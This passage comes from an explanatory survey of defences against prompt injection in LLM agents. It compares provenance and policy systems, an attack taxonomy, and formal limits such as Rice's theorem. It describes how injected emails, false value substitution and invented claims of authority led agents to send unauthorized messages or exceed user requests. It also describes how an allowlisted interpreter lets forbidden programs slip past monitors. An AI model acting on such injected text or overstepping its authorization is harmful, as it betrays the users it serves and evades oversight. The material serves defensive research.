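| The same, plus the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| The same, plus the provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The provenance policy nearly doubled utility with about the same security. But this test used the FIDES policy without the planning method that hides untrusted text, so the full FIDES system would probably score higher than 33.2%.

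The provenance policy also depends partly on the task, because it checks what the user requested. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PACE* that tracing influence alone can't distinguish a requested action from an induced one. They tested their system on 1,167 cases with parts of it removed and found that most of its security came from comparing effects with the user's request.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

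Some tasks legitimately require the agent to use untrusted data. Suppose the user asks the agent to log in to a shop's website, and the shop emails a six-digit code. CaMeL can complete the login if the planning model anticipates the code. The program then finds the shop's latest email, has the second model extract the six digits, and enters them on the login page. The email supplies an argument but doesn't determine which actions the program takes. If the planning model didn't expect the shop to ask for a code, the program has no step for finding it and the task fails.

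It is harder to handle "do what my manager asks in her latest email", because here the email is supposed to choose the action. There are several ways to allow this:

- The planning model can prepare a short list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding a file, and let the second model choose among them. Anything not on the list fails.
- The harness can treat email from the manager's verified address as trusted. The agent might then also obey text from a stranger that she has forwarded.
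- The user can read the email and approve it as a source of instructions.

Kolluri and colleagues built the last option into a version of FIDES called Prudentia. If an email lists ten tasks, the user approves the email once instead of ten separate actions. On AgentDojo, FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many approvals as Prudentia. The researchers counted approvals in runs without attacks, so they didn't test whether users would notice a malicious instruction among the ten tasks.

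Costa and colleagues classified about 43% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks as ones in which the right actions depend on what the agent reads. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed involved following instructions in a file, which the policy blocked as designed.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, created a benchmark called AgentPI for tasks of this kind. It covers five types, each with a matching attack:

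| What the user asks for | What the attacker's text does |
|---|---|
| Use a particular tool next | Makes the agent use a different tool |
| Copy a value, such as an account number, into the next call | Substitutes a false value |
| Do one thing or another depending on a result | Fakes the result |
| Calculate something, such as the lowest price | Distorts the calculation |
| Follow the instructions in a file | Adds a harmful instruction |

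The researchers tested eight defences with GPT-4o-mini. Progent and another defence, MELON, stopped almost all attacks that switched tools or added instructions. They barely helped against attacks that used false values, faked results or distorted calculations, because the agent still used a permitted tool. Progent also completed fewer than 30% of the legitimate tasks, so some of its protection probably came from stopping the agent from working.

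The tests didn't include CaMeL or FIDES. In a separate survey of 41 published defences, Wang and colleagues judged that 34 either couldn't support such tasks or needed a person's help to do so.

### Which sources may influence which actions

The general rule needs an exception whenever the user wants the agent to act on something it reads, and the right exception depends on the request. The agent may follow instructions in the manager's email if the user says "do what my manager asks", but not if the user says "summarize my inbox". The email and its labels are the same in both cases, so someone has to decide, for each request, which sources may influence which actions.

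*APEX* gives a useful way to separate the problems that remain. It divides attacks by what the user's request authorized:

| Type of harm | Example with the inbox assistant |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized effect: the request didn't permit this action or argument | The user asks for a summary, and the assistant makes a payment |
| Unauthorized influence: the request permitted the action, but not the use of this information | The user asks the assistant to email Ana a list of recent payments, and a stranger's email changes the list |
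| Harm within the authorization: the request permitted both | The user asks for a reply based on an email thread, and an attacker in the thread supplies false facts |

To prevent unauthorized effects, APEX has a model turn each request into a contract before the agent reads anything untrusted. The contract lists the permitted actions and where each argument may come from. A checker then tries to derive every proposed action from the contract and the recorded tool results, and refuses any action it can't derive.

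APEX detects unauthorized influence by substituting random tokens for some untrusted values that the task doesn't need. If a token appears in a proposed action, the agent has used information it had no reason to use, so APEX blocks the action. On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 86.6% of legitimate tasks, about two percentage points less than without a defence.

But the contract is a task-dependent policy, so APEX, like Sapien and Progent, relies on a model to understand the request. *APEX* also acknowledges that no contract written in advance can fully cover a request like "execute the TODOs in this email". Sapien handles this problem by leaving part of the policy open until it has read the source. *APEX* suggests setting explicit limits on who may supply instructions and which actions they may authorize, and asking the user to approve any change to those limits.

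APEX doesn't try to prevent harm that stays within what the user authorized. In the email thread, the labels correctly identify the attacker as one of the writers, but the user asked for a reply based on what those writers said. Excluding the attacker's messages would require other evidence, such as signs that the facts in them are false or that the sender is impersonating someone.

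## What a written rule cannot settle

Most of the attacks that Sapien fails to block stay within what the user authorized. Tiffany and colleagues sorted these attacks by cause:

| Why the policy permitted the attack | AgentDojo | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking it required a judgement about meaning | 82.1% | 84% |
| The policy was looser than it needed to be | 1.8% | 16% |
| The policy left reading tools unrestricted | 16.1% | None reported |

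A better policy writer could fix the loose policies. One policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not the new recipient, and others named the folder for a file but not the file itself. Leaving reading tools unrestricted was a deliberate choice, because an agent often can't predict which pages it will need. However, in one AgentDojo attack, the attacker's only goal is to make the agent visit a certain address.

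Attacks that depend on meaning are harder to stop. In one Toolathlon task, the user asks the agent to compile interview feedback, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a strong hire. The agent uses the right tool and writes to the right file, but the content is false.

The percentages overstate the problem somewhat, because Tiffany and colleagues gave Sapien no credit for its yes-or-no questions about meaning. In addition, 36% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo share one goal, which only requires the agent to include a certain sentence in its reply to the user. A monitor on tool calls can't block that reply because it isn't a tool call.

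### Vague requests

If the user says "handle my inbox", almost any email, calendar change or payment could be part of the job. Sapien can't make the request more precise, so it writes a broad policy. A short, ordinary request such as "reply to Bob" is also ambiguous if the inbox contains emails from two people called Bob, and a hijacked agent could reply to the wrong one. Tiffany and colleagues suggest detecting ambiguous requests and asking the user what they mean before writing the policy.

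Subjective words also make checks hard to specify. All 20 tasks that Tsai and Bagdasarian used to test Conseca required some subjective judgement, such as deciding which files were "important" enough to back up. The policy-writing model has to guess what the user would consider important.

Agents tend to interpret vague permission broadly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested three models in 300 conversations where the user delegated a job without saying what it excluded. The agent then received a request outside that job. With no earlier messages, the models carried it out in 30% to 36% of cases. When the conversation included earlier requests that showed what the job normally involved, the rate fell to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 24% for the other two. The models still carried out over 90% of legitimate requests. But an attacker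 who took part in those earlier exchanges could influence what the agent treated as normal.

An explicit limit worked better. In another 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined an authorized job, such as updating a tracker, with a request to write to someone outside the organization. Without a stated limit, the three models sent the outside email in 6%, 34% and 65% of cases. When the user had said that outside messages needed their approval, two models never sent one, and the third did so in 12% of cases. A monitor could enforce this limit exactly. Users can therefore remove part of the difficulty with vague requests by stating their limits, though few people would think of every limit that matters.

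### Requests that depend on outside text

For a request like "do what my manager asks in her latest email", Sapien postpones part of the policy, and some systems that track provenance ask the user to approve the source. Neither helps if the attacker wrote the text. One type of test request was "follow the instructions in this notice". If the notice tells the reader to pay a fee to the attacker's account, a policy that follows the user's request permits the payment.

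Users rarely mean to give a source unlimited authority. Someone who says "do what my manager asks" is probably thinking of meetings and documents, not their savings. An engineer could add a fixed rule that no email can authorize a payment. This would stop the theft, but the user would have to confirm any genuine payment the manager requested.

### Content that has to be judged

No exact rule can determine whether a summary is faithful to the original document. Even if every sentence in it is true, a summary can mislead by leaving out something important.

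Exact rules work better when the content has one correct form. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) studied a coding agent that uploads a status report to an approved service. An attacker injected text instructing the agent to send a secret to the same service. A rule that checked only the destination let the secret through. Another rule blocked any upload that contained a complete line from the file of secrets. It stopped no legitimate uploads, but two attacks got past it by sending only part of a line.

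The researchers then tried a rule that permitted only an exact approved report. It blocked both attacks but also refused two harmless reports because of their formatting. When they made the rule ignore those formatting differences, it accepted both reports and still blocked the attacks. The tests were very small and used one model, but they illustrate that an exact rule needs a way to convert differently formatted copies of a report into one standard text. A program can do this for copies, but not for every faithful summary of a document.

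### Broad tools and Rice's theorem

The arguments of send_money(Ana, 40) show what the call will do, but a tool like run_python takes a whole program as its argument, and there may be no practical way to work out in advance what that program will do.

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, makes this limit precise. It applies to properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, so two programs that always behave the same way either both have the property or both lack it. If some programs have the property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives "This agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of such a property.

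Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses a standard argument to show why a perfect checker is impossible. Applied to payments, it goes as follows:

1. Take any program M. Write a second program that runs M in isolation and, if M finishes, pays the attacker.
2. The second program is harmless exactly when M never finishes.
3. A checker that was always right about the second program could therefore determine whether M ever finishes.
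4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

The difficult program can be short and easy to read. Suppose it searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and pays the attacker if it finds one. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle's paper appeared in November 2026. Running the program for a while without seeing a payment doesn't show that it's harmless, because the next number could always be the exception. Observation can eventually catch a harmful program when it makes the payment, but it can't confirm that every harmless program is harmless.

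The theorem doesn't rule out a checker that may refuse too much. A checker that refuses every program never permits a harmful one, and a more useful checker could permit only programs in some simple form that it can fully analyse. Let N be the set of programs the user's work needs, P the set the checker permits, and A the set of harmless programs. The checker is good enough if

N ⊆ P ⊆ A

Rice's theorem rules out only a checker for which P equals A. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker can meet the weaker condition and always reach a verdict if some set between N and A is decidable, meaning an algorithm can always determine whether something belongs to it. The Linux kernel has a checker of this kind. It accepts an extension program only if it can prove the program safe, so it rejects some harmless programs.

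In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) find the same limit for guardrails, which can't block every program with a given dangerous behaviour without also blocking some programs that lack it. They also warn that if an allowlist includes an interpreter such as Python, an attacker can supply a forbidden program as input to the interpreter, and the monitor will record only the use of a permitted tool.

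A time limit makes the question answerable, since a checker can run the program in a sandbox until the time is up. Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct checker can be much faster than this on every program, so CAPER's sandbox runs are about as efficient in the worst case as any perfect prediction could be.

Such worst cases are rare among ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were harmful. Running them for 128 steps exposed every harmful program the study could identify. But an attacker can deliberately write a program that does harm only after the test ends.

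A monitor can also enforce a refund limit without predicting everything a program will do. It adds up the payments so far and refuses any payment that would take the total over the limit. This works for any program, as long as every payment has to go through send_money. Engineers can allow run_python fairly safely if the sandbox gives the code no other way to affect anything important. The monitor still can't determine whether the user wanted a payment that falls below the limit, but that isn't a consequence of Rice's theorem, which applies even when the rule is clear.

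### Claims the agent can't verify

Sometimes the agent lacks information that it cannot compute. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. If the approval is genuine, the agent should make the payment, but the email would look the same if the sender had invented the approval.

They analyse such cases using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. According to the theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the norms of the situation. A patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist, for example, but not to an employer. The theory describes each norm with five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply to an agent's actions as well:

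| Parameter | What it covers | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request | The colleague, or someone using their name |
| Receiver | Who gets the result | The owner of the account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are affected | The department that pays |
| Information type | What the request is for | A payment |
| Transmission principle | What authorizes it | The department head's approval |

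Their argument against a perfect policy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts such as who asked for it and with what authority.
2. An attacker can make a false claim about one of these facts that would make the action appropriate if it were true.
3. Without independent evidence, the agent receives the same information whether the claim is true or false.
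4. A fixed policy therefore can't block all such attacks without also blocking some legitimate actions.

Writing a policy for each request doesn't avoid this problem. Such a policy can distinguish a refund request from a request for an inbox summary because the user's words are different. In the travel example, the user's request and the email are the same in both cases, and only the department head's approval of the refund differs.

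An attacker may also appeal to the user's interests without altering these facts. An email might say that an important client will leave unless the assistant confirms a meeting today. Confirming the meeting would help the user if the claim were true, but the agent may have no way to check it.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe their argument as informal, but they prove a conditional version in an appendix. Suppose the agent receives exactly the same information in a legitimate case and in an attack, and let p be the probability that it acts. The agent then carries out the attack with probability p and refuses the legitimate request with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. A more capable model can't do better, because nothing it receives distinguishes the two cases. The proof is simple and clearly correct, but it doesn't show how often such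 pairs of cases occur, which is the important question.

### What the email experiments show

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 8,400 realistic work emails, arranged in pairs. The two emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which claimed in one version but not the other that the assistant already had authority to act. None of the emails contained typical injection phrases such as orders to ignore earlier instructions.

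The researchers gave the emails to Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two classifiers from Meta that scan text for injections. They measured each classifier by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random email with the claim than to a random one without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and the classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59.

This is good evidence that scanning for injections won't catch false claims of authority. But the result isn't surprising, since the researchers had removed the phrases the classifiers were trained to find. Even a perfect classifier could detect only that an email's sender claimed authority, not whether the claim was true.

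They also tested agents on these emails. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 replied to 54.0% of the emails with the claim and 49.8% of those without it. A version trained to resist injections did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively. The claim made little difference because the models often went beyond the user's request even without it.

False claims were much more effective when an attacker could refine them. A model playing the attacker revised its emails after each failure, and eventually made Claude Sonnet 4.6 send an unauthorized email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. In most of the successful attacks, the agent accepted words falsely attributed to the user as the user's own permission.

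In all these attacks, however, the user's task didn't require sending email, so a monitor that withheld send_email for such tasks would have stopped every one. The experiments show that models are poor judges of authority, but they don't test the cases where a policy is bound to fail, which are those where the user wants the agent to act on claims it reads but cannot verify.

### When a trusted channel can settle the question

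The argument is weaker if the agent can verify the claim. For example, the assistant could look for the department head's approval in the company's expenses system. If an email quotes the user, the harness could compare the quotation with the messages the user sent. A cryptographic signature can confirm who sent an email, but not whether its contents are true.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that such checks can resolve particular cases, but argue that an attacker can invent an unlimited variety of situations, while each verification method covers only some of them. A fully autonomous agent will therefore always have to choose between acting too readily and refusing too often. They acknowledge that their theorem doesn't prove that unverifiable cases exist in every deployment, but they expect these cases to become more common as agents gain autonomy.

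This reply is convincing if the agent has to fulfil every legitimate request, but engineers can decide which claims the agent may act on. If the assistant pays refunds only when the expenses system contains an approval, an attacker gains nothing by inventing a new story. A colleague with a genuine verbal approval then has to wait until someone records it. That delay seems acceptable for payments, since employers often require a recorded approval already. The same rule would be much more disruptive for everyday correspondence, where few claims have any record to check them against.

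The paper's title therefore overstates its argument. Engineers can prevent an attack that relies on a false claim by making the agent refuse to act on unverified claims, but this will make the agent less useful.

### Using a model as the judge

A language model can make some judgements that an exact rule can't. For example, it can check a summary against the original document because it has both texts. But it can't tell a genuine approval from an invented one if the available evidence doesn't distinguish them. It may also have to read text that an attacker wrote, which could mislead it.

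The harm an attacker can do by fooling the judge depends on what the judge is allowed to decide. Sapien's judge can only restrict what the rest of the policy permits, so fooling it leaves the user no worse off than the same policy without a judge would.

Letting a model approve actions in place of the user carries more risk. Claude Code's auto mode does this to reduce permission requests. Anthropic reports that the model blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted. The 17% figure doesn't cover attacks designed to fool the model, which could succeed more often. Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox.

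A judge also helps little when the attacker's instruction comes through the user. Anthropic concludes that in its phishing exercise, a classifier would have had nothing unusual to detect.

### Asking the user

The user often has information that no model can get. If an electrician's invoice arrives, the user knows whether an electrician came to the house. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian list consulting the user as one way to resolve an ambiguous case.

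But people stop paying attention if an agent asks for approval too often. Anthropic found this with Claude Code, whose users approved about 93% of requests. Experienced users turned on automatic approval about twice as often as new users. They also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests they had switched to watching for trouble. This can work for a skilled programmer, but an interruption may come too late to stop a payment.

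Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request for approval didn't explain what the command would do to the files. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

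Most approval requests in current products show only a command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). More detail would help, but it wouldn't be enough. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, cites earlier research showing that people don't necessarily understand a request just because it is on the screen.

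The best approach is probably to let rules handle the clear cases and ask the user only about the few that are both uncertain and serious. Tiffany and colleagues point out that the need for confirmation depends on whether an action can be reversed and how much risk the user accepts, which the request doesn't reveal. They suggest adding a separate confirmation rule after Sapien's check.

For the inbox assistant, this rule could require approval for any payment to a new account. The approval request should include the amount, the account number, and the fact that the number came from an email and the user has never paid this account. The harness should write the request from its own records, because a hijacked agent could describe the payment misleadingly.

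Even a careful user can approve the wrong payment. If an attacker has changed the account number on a genuine invoice emailed by an electrician, the user will remember the visit, recognize the amount and have no reason to refuse. To discover the change, the user would have to confirm the number with the electrician, using contact details that didn't come from the email.
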